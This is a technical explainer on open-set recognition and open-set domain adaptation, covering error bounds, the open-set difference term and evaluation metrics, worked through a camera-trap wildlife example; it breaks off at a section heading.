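# Transfer to unseen classes in open-set recognition: how a single "unknown" label changes the error a model carries over from its source domain

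## The setting: a labelled source and a target with extra classes

In machine learning, open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs when some belong to classes absent from the training data. The model has to sort the familiar inputs into their classes and flag the rest, usually with one extra label, "unknown". An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it assigns every input to one of its training classes. The related theory of domain adaptation covers models trained on one dataset and used on another. It gives conditions under which low error on the first dataset carries over to the second, but most of it assumes that both have the same classes.

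In a wildlife survey, for example, ecologists might leave motion-triggered cameras in a reserve, label the photographs by hand and train a classifier on ten species. They then move the system to another region, where the light and vegetation differ. There, 200 of every 1,000 animal photographs show species outside the ten, so the classifier has no correct label for them.

These numbers are invented, but the situation is common. In a similar setup, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, trained on ten African animal classes, including elephant, lion and hyena, and tested on images that included held-out animals such as zebra, giraffe and impala. The held-out animals made up more than three quarters of the test images, but that share was set by the test design and doesn't estimate how often a field camera would photograph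 unfamiliar species. They also point out that SpeciesNet, trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 classes, cannot identify species missing from its training data. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same point.

Tests in new regions can easily miss the problem. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) evaluated camera-trap models on photographs from places absent from the training data, including 10,803 from Kenyan savanna and 11,056 from Malawian woodland. But the test sample contained only images whose label matched a class on the main model's list. Such a test measures how well models recognise known species in new places. In the running example, it would score the 800 photographs of known species and skip the other 200.

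### Domains, classes and risk

A domain is a joint distribution over inputs and labels: how often each kind of photograph turns up, and with which animal in it. The source domain, P_S, supplied the labelled training photographs. The target domain, P_T, is the one in which the classifier works. Known classes are the C classes with labelled examples in the source (here C = 10), and unseen classes are those present in the target without any labelled source example. The novel share, π, is the fraction of target inputs that belong to unseen classes, here 0.2. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, write the target as a mixture, which in this notation is

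P_T = (1 − π) · P_T,known + π · P_T,unseen

When the cameras move to a new region, they record new species, whose distribution is P_T,unseen. The distribution of the known species, P_T,known, may also differ from P_S, for example because leopards are rarer in the new region or because a leopard in dry scrub looks different from one in forest. Chaudhari and colleagues call this change in the known classes background shift.

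A classifier h assigns a label to each input. A loss function assigns a penalty to each answer, and the simplest, zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Risk is expected loss, written R_S(h) on the source and R_T(h) on the target. Under zero-one loss, risk is the error rate, so a classifier that mislabels 5 of every 100 source photographs has R_S = 0.05. The ecologists can measure R_S on labelled photographs they held back, but they can't measure R_T, the figure they care about, because nobody has labelled any photographs from the new region.

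### The closed-set bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out when a classifier trained on the source will do well on the target. Their result covers the closed-set case, in which both domains have the same classes, and it holds for every classifier h in whatever family the learner chooses from:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + Λ

The term d is the discrepancy between the two input distributions. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of source photographs and some fraction of target photographs, and d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. (Ben-David and colleagues use a divergence twice this size and halve it in the bound.) The definition uses no labels, so unlabelled photographs from both regions are enough to estimate d. This is done by training a classifier to tell source images from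 target images; the better the best one does, the larger d is. The estimate depends on the family of classifiers. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two samples that a linear classifier cannot separate and a nonlinear one can. The survey also gives an everyday example of a domain gap, in which fish species filmed in the Mediterranean and in the Indian Ocean may belong to the same family and still look quite different, so a classifier trained on video from one sea will most likely fail in the other.

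The term Λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source risk and target risk that a single classifier in the family can reach. It is large when similar inputs have conflicting labels in the two domains, for instance when a coat pattern marks one antelope species in the old reserve and a different one in the new region. Computing Λ requires target labels, so in practice one assumes that it is small. If that assumption is wrong, shrinking d does not help.

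The proof is short, and unseen classes affect particular steps of it. Let g be the classifier that attains the joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(g) plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most d. On the source, h and g disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_S(h) + R_S(g). Combining these bounds gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + R_S(g) + R_T(g), where the last two terms sum to Λ. Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but these steps don't depend on there being only two.

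Suppose the classifier has R_S = 0.05, with d = 0.08 and Λ = 0.04. Then its error in the new region is at most 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.17. A model inherits risk from its source in the sense that this bound includes the source error, plus 0.12 here for the difference between the domains. The actual error may be much lower, since the inequality gives only an upper bound.

The bound is also loose. The published theorem adds a term for estimating d from finite samples, which depends on the VC dimension of the family (a measure of how many different labellings its classifiers can produce). For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled photographs from each domain, that term alone is about 0.68. The bound is therefore a poor forecast of field error, and is more useful as a list of what has to be small for transfer to work.

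### Where unseen classes break the bound

When we include the 200 photographs again, a classifier with ten outputs gets every one of them wrong, so R_T is at least 0.2 however good the training was.

The inequality still holds, but it is no longer useful. If the target half of the joint error counts mistakes on all animals, every ten-output classifier, including g, has a target risk of at least 0.2, so Λ is also at least 0.2. The bound's guarantee depended on a small Λ, which required one list of labels that fits both domains.

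Adding an eleventh output, "unknown", gives the new species a correct label. Suppose also that the new species look different enough for some classifier in the family to pick them all out. Two classifiers, A and B, give identical answers on every photograph of the ten known species, but A labels the new animals "unknown" and B gives each of them the name of the most similar known species. Because the source contains no new animals, A and B have the same source risk, and more labelled source photographs would not distinguish them, even though their target risks differ by 0.2.

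The inequality also has to hold for B, and this time d is large enough to allow it. A and B never disagree on the source but disagree on 20% of the target, so d is at least 0.2. The extra output has moved the unseen species' contribution to the bound from the joint error to the discrepancy without reducing it, and the ecologists still cannot tell from low source error which of the two classifiers they have.

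The joint error has a related defect. Its source half, R_S(g), measures how well the best joint classifier, g, handles each class in the source, but the source has no photographs of the unseen classes on which to test g. Fang, Lu and colleagues therefore compute the target half on the known classes alone in *Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2019), where they point out that the theory of Ben-David and colleagues covers only closed settings. From here on, Λ means the joint error with this restriction, which changes nothing in the closed-set case. The bound then needs a separate term for the unseen classes, and Fang and colleagues call this term the open set difference.

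Unlabelled photographs from the new region give the learner some information about the new animals, but Chaudhari and colleagues stress that no method can guarantee accuracy better than chance without some assumption about how the known classes change between the domains. This is true even when the learner's family of classifiers contains a perfect one.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers study versions of this problem under several names. The versions differ in what data the learner has and in what may change between the source and the target, so a guarantee for one may not hold for another.

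| Task | Data during training | What may change in use | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Source data only | Anything about the inputs | A flag on unusual inputs |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled source, usually no target data | New classes appear; known classes keep their distribution | A known class or "unknown" |
| Open-set domain adaptation | Labelled source and unlabelled target | New classes appear; known classes may also shift | A known class or "unknown" |
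| Universal domain adaptation | Labelled source and unlabelled target | As above, and some source classes may be absent from the target | A known class or "unknown" |

Huo and colleagues give a good example of why out-of-distribution detection should be kept separate from open-set recognition. A model trained on daylight photographs receives infrared images taken at night. The images look nothing like the training data, so an out-of-distribution detector should flag them. But the animals may belong to species the model was trained on, in which case labelling them "unknown" is a false rejection.

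The ecologists' task depends partly on timing. When they install the cameras, they have no photographs from the new region, so any ability the classifier has to reject unknown species must come from the source. A month later they may have thousands of unlabelled photographs and can adapt the classifier to them. They may also not know whether all ten species live there. If two do not, those two are private to the source and the task is universal domain adaptation, which You, Long and colleagues (2019) defined in *Universal Domain Adaptation* for cases where nobody knows beforehand how the two class lists overlap. According to *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026), the universal case still lacks a theoretical treatment comparable to the open-set bound of Fang and colleagues.

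Usage in the literature is looser than in the table. Fang and colleagues treat open-set recognition as the special case of open-set domain adaptation in which the known classes do not shift, while Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as a task in which the learner has access to unlabelled target data. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) uses "open-set" for a setting in which the candidate list grows from the species known at one camera to all 1,096 classes in the dataset. Every model did worse with the longer list, although the list included the correct class for every animal.

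### Origins

In 2013, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They distinguished classification, which chooses among a given set of classes, from recognition, in which a few known classes sit among many more unknown ones. Their main observation was that a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, divides the input space with a plane and gives everything on one side the same label, including points very far from any training example. A classifier trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs may well label a raccoon as a dog. They concluded that a classifier must be able to reject an input, and that training should penalise it for assigning known classes to regions far from its training data. They called this penalty open space risk.

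They also proposed measuring how open a problem is as 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)), where the target classes are the ones to identify. This measure counts classes, whereas π counts inputs, so openness can change while π stays the same. If the unfamiliar 20% of animals in the new region belong to 15 species, openness is about 24%, but if they belong to 90 species, it is about 57%, with π at 0.2 in both cases.

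*Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Panareda Busto and Gall, 2017) brought the idea into domain adaptation. It used a standard collection of pictures of office objects in 31 classes, taken from Amazon product shots, a good camera and a webcam. Ten classes were common to both domains, ten others served as "unknown" examples in the source, and the remaining eleven served as unknowns in the target. A linear classifier without any adaptation averaged 87.0% accuracy on the ten shared classes in the closed setting and 65.6% in the open one. When it was trained on pictures from the good camera and tested on the Amazon pictures, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 40.0%. Accuracy was measured only on pictures of shared classes in both settings, so the loss must come from the extra class in training, which allowed the classifier to label familiar objects "unknown". Image features have improved a great deal since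 2017 and the percentages are of historical interest, but any classifier with an "unknown" output can make the same kind of error.

Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, removed the source pictures marked as unknown that the earlier learner still had, arguing that a collection diverse enough to convey the idea of "unknown" is expensive to gather. Their source holds only known classes, and their classifier has one output for each known class plus one more. The ecologists are in the same position, since nobody in the old reserve collected pictures of every other animal. This has become the usual form of the problem, and *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2026) defines it by a source class list that is a proper subset of the target's. Fang and colleagues include the extra output in their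 definition of the task. All unseen classes together form "one big unknown class" with the label C + 1, so the classifier need not tell a zebra from a giraffe if both are new to it.

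## What it means to give every unseen class the same label

An "unknown" output needs a rule for when "unknown" is the right answer. Let Y be the true species of the animal in a photograph, which can be any species at all. The usual rule replaces Y with a merged label φ(Y):

φ(y) = y if y is one of the C known classes

φ(y) = u for every other y

If leopards are among the ten known species, a leopard keeps its label. Zebras, wolves and raccoon dogs, which are not among the ten, all get the eleventh label, u. Scoring then compares the classifier's answer with the new label, φ(Y), rather than the original label, Y. Fang and colleagues make this relabelling part of the task's definition. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, a later paper by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), adopts it again "for the sake of simplicity".

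The rule defines the right answer but not how a classifier reaches it. Some classifiers have an eleventh output for "unknown". Others have ten outputs and answer "unknown" when their highest score falls below a threshold. They need the threshold because softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, divides all the probability among the known classes and so cannot return "none of these" (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018, *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*). The method in *Recall and Refine* (2024) has several extra outputs, all of which count as "unknown" in scoring.

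### The case for merging

If the unseen classes were not merged, the ecologists would have to ask for a species name, and a classifier can't learn the name "wolf" from a source with no wolves in it. They also can't list the missing names beforehand. Dhamija and colleagues treat the set of possible classes as infinite, so any training set leaves out infinitely many. With the merged label, there are C + 1 possible answers, fixed before the cameras go up, and new species don't add to them. The risk is then an ordinary expected loss over a finite set of labels, so the tools of learning theory apply to it.

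Testing also takes less work. Someone still has to label a sample of photographs from the new region to measure unknown recall, but they only have to decide whether each animal belongs to one of the ten known classes. They don't have to tell two unfamiliar mongoose species apart, and the score stays the same if taxonomists later split one of those species in two.

Merging unseen classes into one label works best when every unknown animal should be handled the same way. If the software puts all rejected photographs into one folder for an expert, it doesn't need separate labels for a wolf and a raccoon dog.

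### How the target risk splits in two

Averaging the loss ℓ separately over the known and unseen parts of the target mixture gives

R_T(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), φ(Y))]

= (1 − π) · E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | Y known] + π · E[ℓ(h(X), u) | Y unseen]

= (1 − π) · R_known(h) + π · R_unk(h)

Fang and colleagues start their analysis of target error from this identity, which holds exactly for any classifier and any loss. Under zero-one loss, R_known counts both known animals given the wrong known name and known animals rejected as unknown, while R_unk is 1 minus the unknown recall.

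A classifier that never answers "unknown" has an unknown recall of zero, so R_unk = 1 and

R_T = (1 − π) · R_known + π ≥ π

The second term is the floor of 0.2 in the running example, and better training lowers only the first.

Suppose the ecologists' classifier is wrong about 10% of the known animals and never rejects anything. Of 1,000 photographs, it gets 80 known animals and all 200 new ones wrong, so R_T = 0.28. They then add a threshold. The classifier now labels 70% of the new animals "unknown", but it also rejects some known ones, and R_known rises to 13%. It makes 104 mistakes on known animals, 24 more than before, and 60 on new ones, 140 fewer, so R_T falls to 0.164.

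Whether the threshold lowers the total risk depends on π. In a region where only 2% of animals are new, the classifier has a risk of 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.118 without the threshold and 0.98 × 0.13 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.133 with it. The two risks are equal when the added error on known classes, 0.03 × (1 − π), matches the reduction in error on new ones, 0.70 × π, which happens when π is about 4%. Below that, this threshold raises the risk if all mistakes count equally.

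At the other extreme, a classifier that labels everything "unknown" has R_T = 1 − π, which is 0.8 in the running example. In the wildlife test of Huo and colleagues, held-out animals made up more than three quarters of the images, so the same classifier would have had an error below 0.25. Dhamija and colleagues object to measures that treat the unknowns as class C + 1 and pool all the inputs, because the result depends heavily on how many unknown samples the testers included.

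The identity assumes a fixed classifier. If the ecologists also train on unlabelled photographs from the new region, π affects R_unk too, because a rare species supplies fewer examples. Chaudhari and colleagues found that existing methods became markedly worse at detecting a new class as its share of the target data shrank, and they add that existing benchmarks concentrate on large novel classes. Unknown recall measured on such a benchmark may therefore overestimate recall in a region with few new animals.

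### What the merged label leaves out

**Confusions among unseen classes.** Suppose the 200 new animals belong to 15 species. One system sorts them correctly into 15 groups and marks each group as new, while another puts all 200 into one group marked as new. Both have R_unk = 0, although only the first has separated the species, which is a different task from recognizing that the animals are new. Similarly, a photograph assigned to the wrong extra output in *Recall and Refine* still counts as correct.

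**Differences in severity.** Suppose instead that the new animals are raccoon dogs and wolves, and that herders rely on the cameras for warnings about wolves. A classifier that misses 60 raccoon dogs has the same R_unk as one that misses 60 wolves. Replacing zero-one loss with a more elaborate loss doesn't help if the new loss still takes the merged label as input. The penalty ℓ(h(x), u) can depend on the name the classifier gave, so that calling a new animal "leopard" is penalized more than calling it "hare", but it can't depend on whether the animal was a wolf, because φ has removed that information.

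**The label list.** Whether a zebra is unknown depends on who wrote the list of source classes. If a second team trained on the same ten species plus zebras, the same photograph would be an unseen class for one model and a known class for the other. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) puts it briefly: "Novelty is an agent-specific concept." (A class may also be absent from the labels and present in the data used for pretraining, so that it is new to the list but not to the model.)

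The division between known and unknown classes in a benchmark can be arbitrary. In the usual protocol for Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, the first 25 categories in alphabetical order are known and the other 40 are unknown. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice can matter a great deal. It compares methods on 11 types of radio signal using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unseen input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one (50% is chance). With two types held out, a standard method that rejects inputs whose highest raw score is low reached 90.6%. With those two and two more held out, it fell to 59.6%, while its accuracy on known types stayed at 97 to 98%. A specialised radio classifier rose from 77.7% to 92.5%. Holding out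 more types also leaves fewer known ones, so the experiment changes two things at once, but dividing the same recordings differently was enough to reverse the ranking of these two methods.

The map φ assumes that every input has a definite class that is either on the list or off it, but some cases are borderline. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a source class called "animal" that contains only dogs and chickens. A tiger could join that class or start a new one, and the paper leaves the choice to the application. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Finer the Better*, mention Persian and Siamese cats, which are one class on a list that includes "cat" and two on a list of breeds. In the camera-trap data used in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, three labels named only a genus, so the evaluation has one score for exact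 species and another that also accepts a related species from the right genus. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* includes tests with rare species that the models had barely or never seen in training but whose names were on the candidate list. Such a species counts as known if we go by the list, but as unseen if we go by the training examples.

An annotator's decision about what counts as a new class can change the reported error substantially. Suppose 50 of the 800 "known" photographs show a regional breed that looks unlike anything in the source, and the classifier gives all 50 the ordinary species name. For the same photographs and the same answers, an annotator who accepts the name finds 164 mistakes in 1,000, while one who considers the breed a new class finds 214, because the 50 correct answers become misses and π rises from 0.20 to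 0.25.

### A mixture whose make-up can change

The label u covers a mixture of classes. If species j makes up a share w_j of the unseen animals and the classifier rejects a fraction r_j of its photographs, then

unknown recall = w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2 + …

Suppose the classifier rejects 90% of raccoon dogs but only 40% of wolves, perhaps because wolves look like the domestic dogs on its list. In the first season, 90% of the new animals are raccoon dogs and 10% are wolves, so unknown recall is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. The next season, the proportions are reversed, and recall is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. Raccoon dogs and wolves look as they did before, the novel share is still 0.2, and R_known is still 13%, but the target risk has risen from 0.134 to 0.214.

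If two known species had swapped proportions like this, the change would be label shift, in which the classes occur in new proportions but each class looks the same as before. Methods for correcting label shift depend on each class looking the same. Merging the unseen classes into u breaks that condition, because a change in their proportions changes what u looks like. The typical "unknown" animal used to look like a raccoon dog and now looks like a wolf.

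The classifier misses more of the new animals, so the number it labels "unknown" falls from 170 to 90 per 1,000 photographs. Anyone who monitors only its outputs could easily conclude that there are fewer new animals.

The recall figures above are invented, but Dhamija and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, kept it fixed, and changed only the unknown inputs. For each kind of unknown, they set the threshold so that 1% of the unknowns passed as digits. The network then accepted and correctly named 93% of real digits when the unknowns were small colour photographs, 50% when they were letters from the NotMNIST collection, and 8% when they were characters of the Devanagari script. All three sets have the label u. A result such as "the network keeps 93% of digits at a 1% miss rate" therefore applies to one mixture of unknowns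 and may be badly wrong for another.

The known classes can also contain hidden mixtures. Chaudhari and colleagues used photographs of indoor scenes with broad labels such as "shopping", and changed the proportions of the subtypes within each label between source and target. For one method that uses no target data, the AUROC for detecting a new class fell from 0.84 to 0.71. The ecologists can look for subtypes in the known classes because they have labelled photographs of them, but they have no labelled photographs for u.

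Unseen classes can be merged for scoring without training the network on a single "unknown" class. Adding an eleventh output to a ten-digit classifier requires it to gather all unknown inputs into one region of its internal feature space, whatever they resemble, which Dhamija and colleagues regard as a limitation. They instead train the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an unknown example. When the unknowns were Devanagari characters and 1% of them were accepted as digits, this network classified 96% of digits correctly, compared with 75% for a network with an extra output. On a harder task, with photographs as the known classes and house numbers as the unknowns, the extra output did slightly better (48% against 43%). Both approaches also depend on which unknowns are used in training. Training on letters made the digit network more robust to colour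 photographs, but training on colour photographs did not make it more robust to letters.

### How the usual metrics weigh the unknown label

Because the ordinary error rate depends on π, researchers usually report something else. The older choice is an average over classes. OS* is the mean accuracy over the C known classes, and OS is the mean over all C + 1 classes, with "unknown" as one of them. If UNK is the unknown recall, then

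OS = (C · OS* + UNK) / (C + 1)

In the running example, with all ten known classes at 87% and an unknown recall of 70%, OS is (870 + 70) / 11 = 85.5. If unknown recall falls to zero, OS is still 79.1. The unknown label has a weight of 1/11 no matter how many animals it covers, and with 25 known classes the weight drops to 1/26.

Fang and colleagues used OS as their main measure, which can hide a failure to recognise unknown classes. In one face-recognition task with 20 known people, the method of Panareda Busto and Gall, combined with a nearest-neighbour rule for rejection, had an OS* of 44.0 and an OS of 41.9. The two scores differ by only 2.1 points, but solving the formula for UNK gives 21 × 41.9 − 20 × 44.0, which is about zero, so the method recognised practically none of the strangers as unknown.

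Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, proposed a harmonic mean instead:

HOS = 2 · OS* · UNK / (OS* + UNK)

HOS is a harmonic mean, so it is close to the smaller of its two parts when they are far apart. It is 77.6 when the parts are 87% and 70%, and 0 when unknown recall is zero. Bucci and colleagues reran an existing method on Office-Home and found that it almost never assigned the "unknown" label. Its OS was 72.5 and its HOS was 0.1. Their reruns of published methods also gave OS values 1.3 to 4.9 points below the published ones. With ten known classes, losing 54 points of unknown recall lowers OS by 4.9 points, so OS could hardly distinguish a method that had stopped rejecting unknowns from one that was hard to reproduce.

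HOS is now common. Wang and colleagues report it as the H-score, and *Beyond Proposals* (2026), which deals with finding unfamiliar objects within an image, takes the harmonic mean of a precision score for known objects and one for unknown objects. But HOS does not account for π. In the region with 2% new animals, adding the threshold raises HOS from 0 to 77.6 but also increases the number of mistakes.

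One can also choose the weight explicitly. Fang and colleagues define the α-risk as (1 − α) · R_known + α · R_unk, which equals the ordinary target risk when α = π. *OpenAUC* (2022), a study of evaluation measures, objects to a similar weighted score because nobody can set the weight without knowing the share of unknowns beforehand. That is a problem if the α-risk is meant to predict the error rate, but less of a problem if α expresses how much a missed new species matters, which the ecologists can decide without knowing how many there are.

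The table compares three classifiers for the running example, with all known classes equally accurate.

| Classifier | R_T at π = 0.2 | R_T at π = 0.02 | α-risk at α = 0.5 | OS | HOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers "unknown" (known accuracy 90%, unknown recall 0%) | 0.280 | 0.118 | 0.550 | 81.8 | 0 |
| Uses the threshold (87%, 70%) | 0.164 | 0.133 | 0.215 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| Always answers "unknown" (0%, 100%) | 0.800 | 0.980 | 0.500 | 9.1 | 0 |

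Because the two measures use different weights, the classifier that always answers "unknown" has a slightly better α-risk at α = 0.5 than the one that never does, but its OS is more than 70 points worse.

All these numbers describe a classifier at a single threshold. The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, covers the whole range. For each threshold it plots the fraction of known inputs that the classifier accepts and names correctly, called the correct classification rate or CCR, against the fraction of unseen inputs that it accepts as some known class, called the false positive rate or FPR. (Chaudhari and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, flagging a known input as new.) The ecologists' classifier with its threshold is the point at CCR = 0.87 and FPR = 0.30. The two rates come from separate sets of inputs, so the curve doesn't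 depend on π, and anyone who has an estimate of π can get the risk at any point from

R_T = (1 − π) · (1 − CCR) + π · FPR

This also shows how to pick a threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier accept more animals as known, including some from new species, and is worthwhile as long as each additional point of FPR adds more than π / (1 − π) points of CCR. The required gain is 0.25 points when a fifth of the animals are new and about 0.02 when 2% are, so the threshold should be lower when new species are rarer.

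Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it, which they call OSCR. *OpenAUC* shows that a closely related area is the probability that the classifier names a random known input correctly and gives a random unseen input a higher novelty score. This improves on the AUROC, which, as *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out, does not measure accuracy on the known classes. But an area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, two methods had almost the same area, 81.2 and 81.5. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known signals, the first let through 90% of the unseen ones and the second 54%. *GHOST* (2025) criticises the area for this reason and suggests reporting the FPR where the CCR is 95% of the classifier's accuracy without rejection.

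HOS and OSCR don't depend on how many unseen inputs a test contains, but they still depend on which ones. UNK and FPR are averages over the mixture of unseen classes in the test, so the change from raccoon dogs to wolves would alter both. Some evaluations therefore break the results down. *Beyond Proposals* reports its scores separately for several divisions into known and unknown classes, and *SphOR* (2025) uses a benchmark that separates the unknown classes into "easy" and "hard" ones by their similarity to the known classes. The ecologists could likewise report a recall of 90% for raccoon dogs and 40% for wolves instead of a single 85%, but somebody would first have to identify the species in a sample of the new photographs, which the merged label had made unnecessary.

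## The bound on target error and its open-set difference term

Computing unknown recall, HOS and OSCR requires labelled photographs from the new region. Fang and colleagues proved an upper bound on target risk that applies when the ecologists have only labelled source photographs and unlabelled target ones. Three of its terms come from the closed-set bound: the source risk, the discrepancy d and the joint error Λ. The fourth, the open-set difference Δ, represents the errors on unseen classes, and the ecologists can estimate it without target labels if they know the novel share π.

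### Counting surplus names

Suppose the classifier gives a known name to 98% of source photographs and labels the other 2% "unknown". If the ten known species look the same in the new region, it should also name about 98% of the 800 photographs of known species there, or 784. It names 820 of the 1,000 photographs, so under that assumption the extra 36 must show new species that it mistook for known ones. To calculate this, the ecologists need to know how many photographs show known species, but not which ones.

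Δ is the surplus divided by the number of known animals, here 36/800 = 0.045. The general definition works for any loss. Score the classifier as if "unknown" were the right answer to every photograph, and let U_S(h) and U_T(h) be its average loss on the source and on the target. Under zero-one loss these are the fractions of photographs that receive a known name, 0.98 and 0.82 in the example. Then

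Δ(h) = U_T(h) / (1 − π) − U_S(h)

Labelling more target photographs "unknown" makes U_T smaller, which lowers Δ. Fang and colleagues write that a larger target term implies more samples classified as unknown, but this is true of the weight on the term, not of the loss itself. An algorithm that puts more weight on U_T reduces it further by rejecting more samples. The second term discourages rejection in the source, because labelling source photographs "unknown" lowers U_S and raises Δ.

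The theorem holds for every classifier h in the family:

R_T(h) / (1 − π) ≤ R_S(h) + 2d + Λ + Δ(h)

Here d compares the source inputs with the known part of the target, P_T,known, excluding the new species. Λ is the joint error restricted to known classes, as before. The loss must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, as zero-one loss does. The family must also contain the classifier that labels every input "unknown", or classifiers arbitrarily close to it. A family of threshold classifiers meets this condition if the threshold can go above every possible score.

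### Proof

Start from the split of the target risk into known and unseen parts, and divide it by 1 − π:

R_T / (1 − π) = R_known + π · R_unk / (1 − π)

For the first part, the closed-set proof from the first section, applied to known target animals alone, gives

R_known(h) ≤ R_S(h) + Λ + d

For the second part, let U_K be the loss against "unknown" on known target animals alone. The target is a mixture, so U_T = (1 − π) · U_K + π · R_unk. Dividing by 1 − π and subtracting U_S gives

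Δ = π · R_unk / (1 − π) + (U_K − U_S)

The bracket is the difference between two disagreement rates. U_K is how often h disagrees with the all-"unknown" classifier on known target animals, and U_S is how often it does so on the source. Both classifiers belong to the family, so the rates differ by at most d. Δ therefore equals π · R_unk / (1 − π) up to an error of at most d in either direction. Adding the two parts gives the theorem, with one d from each. (In the published appendix, several lines of the second part print the target loss against "unknown" where the source loss belongs.)

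The second part is useful by itself, because it limits the error on unseen classes:

R_unk ≤ (Δ + d) · (1 − π) / π

With π = 0.2, d = 0.05 and Δ = 0.045, R_unk is at most 0.38, so the classifier recognises at least 62% of the new animals. If only 2% of the animals are new, the factor (1 − π)/π rises from 4 to 49. A d of 0.05 alone then adds 2.45 to the bound on R_unk, which cannot exceed 1. When new species are rare, the ecologists would need a much smaller discrepancy for the bound to be informative about recall.

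### The bound on two classifiers

The table applies the theorem to the ecologists' classifier with and without its threshold, taking d = 0.05 and Λ = 0.06. With the threshold, the classifier rejects 2% of source photographs, 5% of known target animals and 70% of new ones.

| | Never answers "unknown" | Uses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Source risk, R_S | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Source photographs given a known name, U_S | 1.00 | 0.98 |
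| Target photographs given a known name, U_T | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Open-set difference, Δ | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| R_S + 2d + Λ + Δ | 0.46 | 0.265 |
| Bound on R_T | 0.368 | 0.212 |
| True R_T | 0.28 | 0.164 |

For the classifier without a threshold, Δ is exactly π · R_unk / (1 − π) = 0.25, because it names every animal in both regions. For the classifier with a threshold, which names 60 new animals, the same expression gives 60/800 = 0.075, but Δ is only 0.045. The threshold rejects 5% of known animals in the new region and 2% in the old one, so it rejects 24 more known animals than it would at the old region's rate. In Δ, these 24 extra rejections offset 24 of the 60 new animals that the classifier named. One of the two copies of d in the theorem allows for this effect.

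Classifiers A and B from the first section agree on all known species and differ only on new ones, so the closed-set theory could not distinguish them. A rejects all 200 new animals and has Δ = 0.8/0.8 − 1 = 0, while B assigns each of them to a known species and has Δ = 0.25. Unlabelled target photographs and π are therefore enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

The ecologists can compute R_S + Δ, which is 0.30 without the threshold and 0.105 with it. Ranking the two classifiers by this sum gives the right order, but the theorem does not guarantee this, even though d and Λ are the same for every classifier in the family. Applying the same argument in the other direction shows that R_S + Δ can differ from R_T / (1 − π) by up to Λ + 2d on either side, which is 0.16 here. The ranking is therefore guaranteed only when the sums for two classifiers differ by more than 0.32, and these differ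 by 0.195.

### What the ecologists would need to know

At π = 0, Fang and colleagues' theorem is weaker than the original closed-set theorem, even though they present the closed-set theory as a special case of theirs. Δ is then U_K − U_S, which can be as large as d, so the general guarantee becomes R_T ≤ R_S + 3d + Λ. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues has a single d. For the classifier that never rejects, the older bound gives 0.16 and the newer one 0.26. Two of the three copies of d come from the second part of the proof and from measuring Δ, and neither step is needed when there are no unseen classes.

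The bound depends on an accurate value for the novel share, π. In the threshold example, suppose the ecologists believe that 10% of the animals are new, when the true share is 20%. They compute Δ as −0.069 and the bound as 0.136, which is below the true risk of 0.164. If they believe 30%, Δ is 0.191 and the bound is 0.288, which is safe but loose. Underestimating π can therefore make the theorem appear to guarantee something false. A later section covers the further assumptions under which π can be estimated from unlabelled data.

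The discrepancy is harder to obtain because it compares the source with known animals in the target, and nobody has marked which target photographs show them. If the ecologists use all target photographs instead, the new species count towards the discrepancy, which then exceeds 0.2 as easily as it did in the closed-set bound. If they first remove the photographs that the classifier rejects, their estimate of d depends on the classifier that d is supposed to help them judge.

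Λ needs target labels, so it remains an assumption.

Finite samples loosen the bound further. Fang and colleagues give a version that replaces R_S, U_S and U_T with sample averages and adds terms that depend on the Natarajan dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two classes. For a dimension of 1,000, ten known classes, π = 0.2 and a million photographs from each domain, those terms total about 2.5. R_T / (1 − π) cannot exceed 1.25, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the terms to 0.1 would take about 860 million photographs from each domain, and the formula would still assume that d and Λ are known exactly.

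### DAOD

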